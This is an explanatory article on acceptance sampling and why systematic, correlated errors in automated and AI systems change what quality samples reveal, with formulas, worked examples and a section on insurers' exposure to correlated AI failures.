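# Systematic and Random Errors: Why Quality Sampling Can Fail for Automated Processes

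## Random errors, systematic errors and how acceptance sampling works

Acceptance sampling is a method of statistical quality control in which an inspector draws a random sample from a large batch of items (the lot), counts the defective ones, and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on that count. Engineers in the Bell telephone system developed it in the 1920s for telephone equipment, and organisations now apply it to medicines, invoices and the labelled data used to train machine-learning systems. Its arithmetic suits errors that occur at random, but an automated process often repeats the same mistake whenever the same circumstances arise. How much of the method remains valid in that case depends on what one wants to infer from the sample.

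Suppose two offices each decide 10,000 benefit claims a month, and each gets 1% of them wrong. In the first office, several dozen clerks decide the claims, and occasionally one of them misreads a date or swaps two digits. The 100 wrong decisions are scattered and have nothing in common. In the second office, one computer program decides every claim. It gets 100 wrong, all of the claims where the claimant has income from abroad, and it will get such claims wrong again next month. An auditor who samples finished files at random is equally likely to pick a wrong one in either office. Finding one of the clerks' errors doesn't help the auditor find the rest, but an auditor who works out why the program failed on one claim can find the other 99.

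### Two kinds of error

The clerks make random errors, which occur by chance, so knowing where one occurred doesn't help predict where the next will. The program makes a systematic error, which has a fixed cause and recurs whenever the same conditions do. The feature of an input that sets off a systematic error, here the foreign income, is called its trigger condition.

Two other fields use the same pair of words in slightly different senses. In measurement, the words describe errors in repeated measurements of the same object. The JCGM, the joint committee that maintains the international vocabulary of metrology, defines systematic error as the part of the error that stays constant or varies predictably across those measurements, and random error as the part that varies unpredictably. If a bathroom scale reads two kilos too heavy, that error is systematic, and anyone who knows about it can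 subtract the two kilos. Metrologists generally assume that random error averages out to zero.

Safety engineers sort failures by their causes. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, quotes the definitions in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems. A random hardware failure happens at a random time, as parts degrade. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar will remove it. Engineers can estimate the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, according to a note in the standard reproduced in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post on a safety engineers' mailing list. They cannot do this for systematic failures, because they cannot easily predict the events that lead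 to them. According to an ISO technical report on reliability modelling, quoted in the *Random Failure* entry of the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, a systematic failure occurs with probability 1 when certain conditions hold.

The program in the second office fits the engineers' sense of "systematic" well, because it fails whenever a claim includes a foreign income. Chance affects only how many such claims arrive.

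### The line does not run between people and machines

Clerks who share a bad instruction make systematic errors too. Carer's Allowance is a British benefit for unpaid carers, and a carer who earns more than a set limit loses it. When a carer's pay fluctuates, officials have to average the earnings. From April 2015 to September 2025, their guidance on how to do this did not match the law, so the same error recurred for ten years in cases with irregular earnings. The Welsh Government (2025) stated that the department had wrongly told some carers to repay their allowance. According to the UK Parliament's *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review into overpayments* (2026), a ministerial statement, the department expects to review more than 200,000 cases and to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of around 25,000 carers.

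Language models can also make random errors, since many of them choose each word partly by chance and can answer the same question differently on a second run. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested a model-based system for reviewing prescriptions by running it ten times on each of 190 patients. Results were highly consistent for only 27 patients (14.2%). A second language model, used to score the reviews, was about five times more consistent. Setting a model's "temperature" to zero, so that it picks the most likely word at each step, greatly reduces this variation but does not eliminate it. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, attributes the remaining variation to the few items where a model finds two options almost equally likely.

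In other tasks, the models' answers hardly vary. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) put clinical decisions to 12 models, ten times per case, and measured how evenly each model's answers split, on a scale from 0 (always the same answer) to 1 (an even split). Eleven of the 12 models had a median of zero, while a panel of physicians deciding individual cases had a median of 0.855.

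Consistency of this kind does not show that answers are correct. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, tested 13 "decision models", which pick from fixed options instead of writing text, on 1,273 examination questions. Each model gave the same answer in all three runs on between 92.3% and 100% of the questions. Yet the most accurate model was wrong on about 11%, so every model must have repeated some of its mistakes in all three runs. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, reports two tallies of 30 targets. In one, 24 targets received the same label on every repetition, and three of those labels were wrong. In the other, 25 targets did, and four of those labels were wrong.

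A model may well produce both kinds of error. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models each question at least 30 times and split the total error into bias (the consistent part) and variance (the part that changes from run to run). Variance made up a larger share of the total error as models reasoned longer or took more actions, across multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety tests. The share differed considerably between the models, which date from 2025, but the trend was the same. A system may therefore err systematically on short, easy work and much more erratically on long assignments.

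All these experiments are limited because they repeat a single input. A model can give the same wrong answer to one odd question every time and still answer every similar question correctly. An office with 10,000 different claims mainly needs to know whether a whole group of claims shares a cause of failure, and repeated runs on one claim cannot establish that.

### From telephone parts to ISO 2859

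The statistical treatment of inspection began at Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the telephone company AT&T. The textbook chapter *Introduction Historical Background* recounts how the physicist Walter Shewhart took on the company's inspection data in 1924 and conceived the idea of statistical control. In his account, a stable process has some unavoidable chance variation, and any variation beyond that has a special cause that can be found and removed. His colleague Harold Dodge worked on the narrower question of how many pieces to inspect when a lot of material comes in, which he and Harry Romig turned into a problem in probability. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, set out an economical procedure for judging separate lots. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, published tables that let people without statistical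 training use it.

American industry was slow to adopt these methods. By 1937 only a dozen or so mass-production industries used them in normal operation. In 1942, during the war, Dodge and Romig completed sampling tables for Army Ordnance, and the armed services taught them in intensive courses. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the US standards institute's handbook, uses bullets to show why sampling is sometimes the only choice. Testing every bullet would leave none to ship, but if none were tested, some might fail in battle.

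The military standard MIL-STD-105A followed in 1950. Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2021), in *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012*, describe it as a compromise between wartime schemes for the Army and the Navy, and find that its core concept and tables barely changed in any later revision. The last revision, MIL-STD-105E, was the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), which the department cancelled in 1995. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had already issued its own civilian version, ISO 2859, in 1974. ISO published the third edition of the main part, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), in January 2026. Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, reports plans to revise the American counterpart as well.

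Acceptance sampling is less common than it once was. Routine mass inspection of finished goods has been disappearing from industry for decades, as Göb and colleagues acknowledge, though it persists in pharmaceuticals, medical devices and food, where regulators require it. Large buyers found that they could demand more from suppliers. In the early 1980s, Ford required its suppliers to show that their processes were in statistical control, meaning that the defect rate is constant and errors are independent. Smaller firms with less leverage still have to sample incoming goods. The sampling tables also don't extend to very low defect rates. The 1989 military standard covers acceptable defect rates of 0.01% and above, and includes a warning against using it where defect rates in the parts-per-million range are achievable.

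### The plan (n, c)

A single sampling plan consists of two numbers, the sample size n and the acceptance number c. In Dodge and Romig's procedure the inspector

1. draws n items at random from the lot and checks each one;
2. accepts the lot if at most c of them are defective;
3. otherwise checks every remaining item in the lot;
4. corrects or replaces all the defective items found on the way.

Many buyers send the lot back instead of carrying out the third step. Either way, the count determines what happens to the lot. Dodge and Romig stated explicitly that they did not use it to estimate the lot's quality, and the NIST handbook repeats the point.

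How often will a lot pass? Let p be the probability that any one item is defective. If the errors are independent, the probability of finding exactly i defective items in the sample is the probability of one particular arrangement of i bad and n − i good items, multiplied by the number of such arrangements. Adding this up from zero to c gives the probability of acceptance:

$$P_a=\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

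The plan (60, 1) means checking 60 items and accepting the lot if no more than one is defective. If 1% of items are defective, the chance of finding none is 0.99^60, or 0.547, and the chance of finding exactly one is 60 × 0.01 × 0.99^59, or 0.332. The lot therefore passes about 88% of the time, so the plan would accept most months' work from either of the two offices. If 5% are defective, the two probabilities fall to 0.046 and 0.145, and the lot still passes about 19% of the time.

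Strictly, this binomial formula describes a sample from a continuing process. For a finished lot of N items with D defective ones, the inspector draws without putting anything back, and each draw slightly changes what is left. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the exact expression, the hypergeometric formula:

$$P_a=\sum_{i=0}^{c}\frac{\binom{D}{i}\binom{N-D}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

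With 60 items out of 10,000 the two agree closely. They part company when the sample is a sizeable fraction of the lot.

Plotting the probability of acceptance against the true defect rate gives the plan's operating characteristic curve. Ideally, every lot with a defect rate below some limit would pass and every lot above it would fail, but only checking every item without mistakes achieves that. The curve of any real sampling plan slopes more gradually, and two points on it describe the plan. The acceptance quality limit (AQL) is the highest defect rate that counts as satisfactory, and the producer's risk is the probability that the plan rejects a lot of that quality. The lot tolerance is a defect rate so high that the buyer wants such lots rejected nearly always, and the consumer's risk is the probability that the plan accepts one. The producer's and consumer's risks are conventionally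 set at 5% and 10%, which gives the (60, 1) plan an AQL of about 0.6% and a lot tolerance of about 6.3%. Lots in the wide range between those two rates are accepted or rejected largely by chance.

Narrowing the band requires a much larger sample. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the example of a lot of 500 items with an AQL of 5%. To hold the consumer's risk near 20% for lots that are 15% defective, the inspector needs a sample of 51 items and an acceptance number of 5. Holding the same risk for lots that are 8% defective takes a sample of 226 items, nearly half the lot.

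The plan with the smallest sample does not always require the least inspection. For lots of 1,000 pieces, a lot tolerance of 3% and a consumer's risk of 10%, Dodge and Romig listed seven plans that protect the buyer equally well, then compared the amount of inspection each requires when the product normally runs at 0.45% defective. The plan (75, 0), which samples 75 pieces and allows no defectives, rejects 28.7% of these acceptable lots. The inspector must then check the rest of each rejected lot, which brings the average to 340 pieces inspected per lot. The plan (170, 2), which samples 170 pieces and allows up to two defectives, rejects only 4.2% and averages 205.

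Full checking of the failed lots also limits the average defect rate in outgoing lots. Very good lots pass with few defects, while very bad lots mostly fail and inspectors remove their defects. The average is therefore highest when incoming quality is between these extremes. For the plan (50, 2) on lots of 2,000, that maximum is about 2.7%, however poor the incoming work. Dodge and Romig date this second kind of guarantee to 1927, three years after the first.

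### Samples with no defects at all

Where errors are serious, people often set c at zero, so that a single defective item sinks the lot. The binomial sum then reduces to one term, (1 − p)^n, the chance that all n items are good. To have at most a 5% chance of a clean sample when the true defect rate is p, one needs (1 − p)^n to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms, and remembering that the logarithm of 1 − p is negative, gives the smallest adequate n:

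$$n=\frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For p = 5% the formula gives 58.4, which rounds up to 59 items. For 1% it gives 299 items, and for 0.1% it gives 2,995. Dividing 3 by the defect rate gives nearly the same result, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The formula does not depend on lot size, so ruling out a defect rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 defect-free items whether the stream contains a million decisions or a hundred million. Ruling out a defect rate one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many items.

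The price falls on good work too, as these acceptance probabilities for three plans show.

| True defect rate | (60, 1) | (59, 0) | (299, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 94.3% | 74.1% |
| 0.5% | 96.3% | 74.4% | 22.3% |
| 1% | 87.9% | 55.3% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 66.2% | 30.4% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 19.2% | 4.8% | under 0.1% |

An office that must have no errors in a monthly sample of 299 decisions will fail about one month in four, even if only one decision in a thousand is wrong.

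If a lot's defect rate is 1% or worse, a sample of 299 will be clean at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that a lot with a clean sample is 95% certain to be less than 1% defective, though people tend to read it that way. Suppose every lot from a supplier is exactly 1% defective. About 5% of the lots will pass, and every lot that passes will still be 1% defective. Göb and colleagues distinguish these two probabilities carefully. The conventional risks, which are calculated from a given defect rate, are useful for designing a plan. After sampling, the probability that a particular lot is bad also depends on what was known about the supplier beforehand, and Göb and colleagues would like the ISO standards to provide for calculating it.

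### What the arithmetic takes for granted

Dodge and Romig stated most of their assumptions openly, and later standards have kept them. There are five.

1. The inspector selects at random. Dodge and Romig pictured numbered chips in a mixing bowl, one for each piece in the lot. Taking the top of the pile, or the files that happen to be closed, will not do. If a lot has layers of different quality, they advised drawing at random from each layer in proportion to its size.
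2. The defect rate is constant. Dodge and Romig worked out their most economical plans for "uniform product", by which they meant that the probability of a defective piece stays at one definite value. The 1989 military standard likewise supposes a series of lots from a stable environment, and ISO restricts its scheme to one producer using one production process.
3. Errors are independent, so that one defective item makes the next no more and no less likely to be defective. Göb and colleagues write the model out as a sequence of identical, independent trials, like tosses of a single weighted coin.
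4. Checking is free of error. Dodge and Romig assumed that the inspector never overlooks a defect, an assumption that anyone who has proofread a long document will find generous. The 2026 ISO standard has a clause on inspection errors.
5. All defects are equally bad, since the plan only counts them. The military standard softened this by sorting defects into critical, major and minor, and by allowing a separate AQL for each group. Within a group, one still counts as one.

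Which of these assumptions matter depends on the conclusion being drawn. Random selection and accurate checking are enough to support a statement about how many defective items a finished lot contains, because the hypergeometric formula holds however the defects got there. The constant rate and independence matter when someone uses the sample to draw conclusions about the process or future lots. The fifth assumption concerns whether the number of defects is the right thing to care about.

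None of the five is specific to factories. The 1989 military standard already listed data, records and administrative procedures among its applications, and ISO still does. In machine learning, companies pay annotators to label text or images and then pay experts to check the labels. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, treat each batch of labels as a lot. The user sets an acceptable error rate, an unacceptable one and the two risks, and a short search finds the plan. Starting from c = 0, the search computes the largest sample that still passes good batches often enough and the smallest sample that fails bad batches often enough. If the smallest does not exceed the largest, the plan uses the smallest; otherwise, c goes up by one and the search repeats. This method needed up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the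 error rate to a set precision, which is plausible because it takes less evidence to tell whether a rate is above or below a threshold than to estimate it precisely.

Klie and colleagues state explicitly that acceptance sampling assumes independent errors. Because labels within a sentence often depend on one another, they recommend sampling whole sentences instead of single labels, and whole images instead of the individual boxes drawn on them. This accounts for dependence within a sentence, but not for an annotator who has misunderstood a guideline and will repeat the same mistake in every sentence where it applies.

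## What correlated errors do to the evidence in a sample

A random sample can be used to estimate how many errors a finished batch of work contains even when the errors are correlated, though people often say that sampling fails in that case. The two offices each get 100 of 10,000 claims wrong, one through the clerks' scattered slips and the other because its program fails on foreign income. In each office, an auditor numbers the month's claims, has a computer draw 299 of the numbers at random, and checks those files. The chance that all 299 are correct is 4.7% in either office.

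The chance of drawing a sample with no wrong claims is the same whether or not the errors are correlated, because the auditor samples at random. The computer is equally likely to draw any set of 299 numbers, and the share of those sets that contain no wrong claim depends only on how many wrong claims there are. That share would be the same even if all the wrong claims were in one drawer. The hypergeometric formula counts these sets, so it doesn't require errors to be independent.

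Econometricians have made the same point more generally. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, relies on a result by Abadie and colleagues. They show that the need to correct for clustering depends on how the sample was drawn, and that correlation among the items does not by itself require a correction. The auditor learns only the overall error rate of that one lot, and a sample can easily miss a fault confined to a small group of claims.

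### Mood's theorem

Independent errors also cause a problem for sampling, because the number of defects in a sample doesn't help predict the number in the rest of the lot. The statistician Alexander Mood pointed this out in 1943. Suppose a process makes each item defective with the same probability p, independently of the others. An inspector draws n items at random from a lot of N and finds i defects, leaving an unknown number j in the other N − n items. Mood's theorem states that i and j are independent.

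Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory*, gives a short derivation. The probability that the whole lot contains i + j defects is binomial. Given that total, the probability that exactly i of them land in the sample is hypergeometric. Multiplying the two gives

$$P(i,j)=\binom{N}{i+j}p^{i+j}(1-p)^{N-i-j}\cdot\frac{\binom{i+j}{i}\binom{N-i-j}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

Once the factorials are written out, most of them cancel, leaving

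$$P(i,j)=\left[\binom{n}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}\right]\cdot\left[\binom{N-n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{N-n-j}\right]$$

The first bracket contains only i and the second only j, so i and j are independent. This also follows without algebra if each item is a separate toss of the same weighted coin, because the sample and the remainder are then different sets of tosses.

Suppose a process is known to have a steady 1% defect rate, and an inspector samples 299 items from each lot of 10,000. The inspector should expect 97 defects among the 9,701 unchecked items whether the sample contains no defects or six. An inspector who releases the lot with the clean sample and sends the other back for full checking is therefore choosing between them by luck.

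Puntel (1995), in *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, a master's thesis on a maker of car air-conditioning compressors, writes that the quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming used the theorem in 1950 to argue against sampling plans. In January 1991, an article by Allison and Ude in *Quality Australia* went further and concluded that a sample contains no information about its lot. Barnett wrote the derivation above as a reply. Because the sample is part of the lot, its count is correlated with the lot's count, even though it is not correlated with the remainder's. The correlation is √(n/N), or 0.17 for 299 items out of 10,000, and knowing the sample result reduces the variance of the lot's total by 3%. Barnett is right, but the gain is small because it comes only from knowing the results for the items already checked.

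A more important limit is that the theorem assumes p is known. Someone who doesn't know p can use the sample to learn about it, and therefore about the unchecked items. Göb and colleagues state that the sample and remainder are independent only for a given value of the process's defect rate. An auditor's first sample from an unfamiliar office is therefore very useful, while the theorem fully applies to the hundredth, when the rate is well known and has never changed.

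Puntel objects that control charts, which the critics recommended in place of sampling plans, also depend on samples and are open to the same argument. That is correct for a process that never changes, since a chart would have nothing to detect, but people use both tools because processes change.

### Why inspection needs lots that differ

In *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, Hald (1978) considered a producer who knows the normal defect rate, finds it satisfactory, and wants to keep the cost of inspection and rejection as low as possible. If the process never went wrong, the producer should accept every lot without inspection. (When a steady rate is bad enough, Deming's cost rule is to check everything instead.) But sooner or later a process does go wrong, and until someone notices, it produces poor lots, which Hald called outliers. To protect against outliers,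 the producer must sample every lot and will reject some normal ones by mistake.

Hald also found, from experience, that defect rates usually vary from lot to lot even in normal production. Inspection must then also sort the unsatisfactory lots from the satisfactory ones, which requires much larger samples because some lots lie close to the limit and are hard to classify. The best sample size grows with the logarithm of the lot size when all normal lots share one rate, but with the two-thirds power of the lot size when rates vary continuously and some lots exceed the tolerance. The Dodge and Romig plans assume a single rate, yet in Hald's worked example they cost little more than the best possible plan for small and medium-sized lots.

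Differences between lots make errors correlated: if some lots are much worse than others, two items from the same lot are more likely to be both good or both defective than two items from different lots. The intraclass correlation measures how alike items in the same group are, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, items from the same lot are no more alike than items from different lots. At 1, every lot is either entirely good or entirely defective, so checking one item shows which. Acceptance sampling sorts lots by their samples, which works only if errors are correlated within lots (an intraclass correlation above 0), so the popular claim is backwards in this respect.

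### Samples drawn in groups

Correlation makes a sample less reliable than it appears when the inspector draws whole groups of items but counts the items as if each had been drawn separately. Food inspectors had this problem with dried fruit and nuts. A lot might contain several thousand boxes, and finding and opening a box cost many times as much as inspecting one more fruit, so inspectors wanted to take many items from few boxes. Dunnett and Hopkins (1952), in *Two-Stage Acceptance Sampling by Attributes*, noted that defects may be unevenly spread between boxes, which makes the number found vary more than the binomial formula predicts. They designed a plan that samples boxes first and then items within them, and they included the extra variation when calculating the plan's risks.

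Suppose the sample consists of groups of m items, and the intraclass correlation within groups is r. Each item contributes its own variance to the total, plus a shared part, r times as large, with each of the other m − 1 items in its group. The variance of the sample's error rate is therefore larger than for independent items by the factor

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)r$$

The survey statistician Leslie Kish set out the design effect in 1965. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would be equally informative. The width of a confidence interval grows with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 makes the interval about 22.5% wider (*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, 2026).

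Testers of AI systems often sample in groups without realizing it. Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot gives wrong advice about refunds. A tester writes 30 prompt templates and fills each with 100 combinations of names, dates and amounts to get 3,000 answers. With r = 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the 3,000 answers carry about as much information as 275 independent ones. Adding more variants would barely help, because the effective sample size for 30 templates cannot exceed 30/0.1, or 300. Writing 60 templates with 50 variants each would also produce 3,000 answers, but would raise the effective sample size to about 508.

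The correction is necessary because the 30 templates represent the thousands of ways customers might ask. If customers only ever sent those 3,000 prompts, checking all the answers would give the exact error rate without any correction.

A single template has a ceiling of its own, 1/r. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), on comparisons of AI models by human judges, gives the number of items one group must contain to match n₀ independent ones:

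$$n=\frac{n_0(1-r)}{1-n_0r}$$

With r = 0.1, nine answers from one template provide as much evidence as five independent answers, and 81 provide as much as nine, but no number of answers from that template provides as much as ten.

Measured correlations in AI evaluations are often higher than 0.1. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four language models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The intraclass correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. The correlation was far higher in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of maintenance advice for industrial equipment with about 45 questions built from each rule. It averaged 0.896 across 30 models, leaving an effective sample of about 130. Accounting for it raised the margin of error on a score of 75% from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5, and three leading models that had seemed to differ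 slightly could no longer be told apart.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly adds the least evidence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Even for the model whose ratings were least correlated, no number of repetitions would have been worth two independent ratings.

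The effective sample size also depends on what is being estimated. In an experiment with documents, *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found that the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. An auditor who computes an effective sample size for typing errors should not reuse it for misapplied rules, which may cluster differently.

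### Correcting the margin of error

In practice an analyst doesn't need to know r in advance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, for AI evaluations in which several questions share a text or a source. The analyst takes each score's deviation from the overall average, adds up the deviations within each group, squares each group's sum, and adds the squares:

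$$SE^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\text{groups}}\Big(\sum_{\text{items in group}}(s-\bar{s})\Big)^2$$

Here s is an item's score and s̄ is the average of all n scores. If errors within a group are unrelated, the scores' deviations from s̄ tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If a whole group succeeds or fails together, the deviations add up, and the group counts as a single observation.

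The method needs many groups. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50, and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also finds that these intervals fail in small evaluations, and gets better results from a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly. The formula does worst on a sample with no errors, because every deviation is then zero and so is the standard error, however few groups there were. Such samples are common with good systems and need a different treatment.

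Grouping can even help in a comparison of two systems. If both answer the same prompts, a hard prompt lowers both scores, so the difference between them varies less than either score alone. *Who Gets Named* therefore applies no design effect to its comparisons between models, since the correction would go in the wrong direction.

### How often a sample is clean when lots differ

To work out what a clean sample is worth, one needs a model of how lots vary. The usual choice gives each lot its own defect rate, which comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Once a lot has its rate, its defects are independent. The number of defects in a sample then follows the beta-binomial distribution. The average defect rate is a/(a + b), and the intraclass correlation within a lot is 1/(a + b + 1). Hald wrote that most records of lot quality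 fit this model rather well, apart from the outliers, and Dunnett and Hopkins used it for their boxes under an older name. The probability that a sample of n is clean is

$$P(\text{no defects})=\prod_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{b+k}{a+b+k}$$

When error rates vary between lots according to a beta distribution, an average rate of 1% and an intraclass correlation of 0.1 give the parameters a = 0.09 and b = 8.91. A sample of 60 items from one lot then has a 0.83 probability of containing no errors, compared with 0.55 if every lot had an error rate of exactly 1%.

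The average defect rate is the same in both cases, but in the beta-binomial case it varies widely between lots. About two-thirds of lots have a defect rate below 0.1%, and these nearly always yield a clean sample. About 6% have a rate above 5%, and they account for most of the defects. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), on deliberate attempts to make AI models misbehave, notes that any positive correlation raises the chance of a clean sample, and that putting the effective sample size into the binomial formula is only a rough shortcut. Here the shortcut treats the 60 items as 8.7 independent ones and gives a 0.92 chance of a clean sample, well above the correct 0.83.

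A bad lot is no more likely to pass inspection when errors are correlated. A lot that is 5% defective passes a zero-defect plan with a sample of 60 about 4.6% of the time either way, because the inspector still draws at random within the lot. The figure of 0.83 is an average over good and bad lots.

A clean sample is stronger evidence about the lot it came from when error rates vary between lots. If all lots have a known rate of 1%, Mood's theorem applies and the expected rate among the unchecked items stays at 1%. In the beta-binomial example, the expected rate falls from 1% to 0.13%, because a clean sample suggests that the lot is one of the many good ones.

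After a clean sample, the chance that the remaining items are flawless depends on what the inspector believed about the lots beforehand. Göb and colleagues consider a lot of 1,200 and a clean sample of 315. If every defect rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible, their formula gives a 26% chance that the remaining 885 items are flawless. If past lots averaged 0.3% defective and only one in a hundred exceeded 3%, the chance is 75%.

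The same clean sample is much weaker evidence about the process's average error rate across many lots. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, a process that averages a 1% error rate produces a clean sample of 299 decisions from one lot about 72% of the time, compared with 5% if errors were independent.

### From this lot to the next

Deming distinguished enumerative problems, which concern an existing stock of things, from analytic problems, which concern the process that will make more of them. Barnett applies the distinction to lots and processes. Textbooks reflect it in two versions of the operating characteristic curve, which Puntel calls type A, for an isolated lot, and type B, for a continuing process. Correlated errors do not affect the type A curve, but they make the type B curve, which comes from the binomial formula, meaningless.

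The accuracy of an auditor's predictions depends on how many distinct versions and conditions the auditor has seen. Suppose each version of a program has its own error rate, the versions average 1%, and the intraclass correlation within a version is 0.1. The rates then vary between versions with a standard deviation of about 3.1 percentage points. An auditor who checks all 10,000 decisions made by one version knows that version's rate exactly. But as an estimate of the average across versions, that rate is a single observation with a standard error of about 3.1 points. Checking another million decisions by the same version would not reduce this error, but checking four versions would halve it, even with far fewer decisions in total.

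Twelve monthly samples from a program that did not change during the year are all samples of one version. They are useful for forecasting as long as both the program and the kind of work it receives stay the same. Changes in the work are easy to overlook. If claims with foreign income rise from 1% of the total to 2%, the program in the example will make twice as many errors without any change to its code.

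### The spread of the total

Someone who has to pay for errors will want to know how many there could be in a bad month, as well as how many there are on average. Let N be the number of decisions, p the average error rate and r the intraclass correlation within a month. The variance of the number of errors is

$$\text{Var}=Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)r]$$

This is the design effect again, with the entire lot treated as one group. For 10,000 decisions with an average error rate of 1%, the expected number of errors is 100 whatever the correlation, but the correlation greatly changes the spread around that number.

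| Intraclass correlation | Standard deviation of the number of errors in 10,000 decisions | Design effect for 60 of those decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 1.06 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.59 |
| 0.1 | 315 | 6.90 |
| 1 | 995 | 60.00 |

Consider a process that makes 10,000 decisions a month with an average error rate of 1%. If errors are independent, nearly every month has between 70 and 130 errors. If errors within a month have a correlation of 0.1 and monthly error rates follow a beta distribution, about two months in three have fewer than ten errors, but about one in 40 has more than 1,000. If all of a month's decisions succeed or fail together, 99 months out of 100 have no errors, and in the remaining month all 10,000 decisions are wrong.

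A correlation of 0.001 would be practically undetectable in samples of 60, where it adds 6% to the variance. But it more than triples the spread of the monthly total, because the formula multiplies the correlation by 9,999. Ordinary quality samples can therefore look consistent with independence even when the risk of a very bad month is much greater than the binomial formula implies.

### Insurers and failures that strike many clients at once

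Insurance depends on the difference between the top and bottom rows of that table. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. The expected cost is $10 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is about $3.1 million, and the insurer can hold enough capital for nearly any year. If all the firms depend on one AI model and fail together, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing in a year and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion.

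In November 2025, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could handle a single loss of $400 million, but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that thousands of unrelated companies now use the same few models for hiring, lending, health care and legal research. A defect in one model could cause a loss at every company that uses it. The paper cites the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 as a precedent from conventional software.

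Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) argue in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the insurers' Geneva Association, that generative AI causes systematic errors because nobody has validated the systems for predictive reliability. They think failures could resemble those of critical infrastructure and spread through an economy.

Insurers normally limit correlated losses by spreading their business across regions and industries, as they do with property. According to Asia Insurance Review, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the AI insurer Armilla argue that this doesn't work for AI because organisations in unrelated sectors may be running functionally identical systems. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) covers research in which the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn that losses can spread even when clients use different providers.

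Existing tests of AI models don't show how strongly errors are correlated. According to Global Reinsurance, the broker Gallagher Re has warned that evaluations don't assess whether a widely used model could fail at many insured companies at once. A high benchmark score may show that errors are rare, but an insurer's losses in its worst year depend on how many errors happen together.

Insurers have started to write policies that limit their exposure to AI failures. Chubb has agreed to cover some AI risks but excludes "widespread" incidents in which one model's failure affects many clients, according to the Marketing AI Institute. Others have sought permission for much broader exclusions. CSIS cites reporting from April 2026 that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Insurers do not have to use an approved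 exclusion, and AIG has said that it has no current plans to use its own.

These exclusions are weak evidence about the size of the correlation, because insurers have other reasons for caution. According to CSIS, the most fundamental obstacle is that insurers can't see how their clients use AI. CSIS also points to a steep rise in lawsuits. Claims data are scarce too. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in 2025 and acknowledged that most answers reflected opinions, not data.

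In a study summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen concludes that insurers can cover operational errors with clear causes and limited losses under carefully designed policies. Failures that hit many organisations at once are much harder to insure. CSIS compares them to nuclear accidents and terrorism. Private insurers would not bear the largest losses from those events by themselves, and the American and British governments stepped in. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar backstop for catastrophic, correlated AI losses.

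## Faults that appear only under particular conditions

Suppose that only 0.5% of claims in the second office include income from abroad. The program still gets all of those wrong and everything else right, so its overall error rate is 0.5%, which is not the rate for either group. An auditor who samples claims at random can't detect the fault until the sample includes a claim with foreign income.

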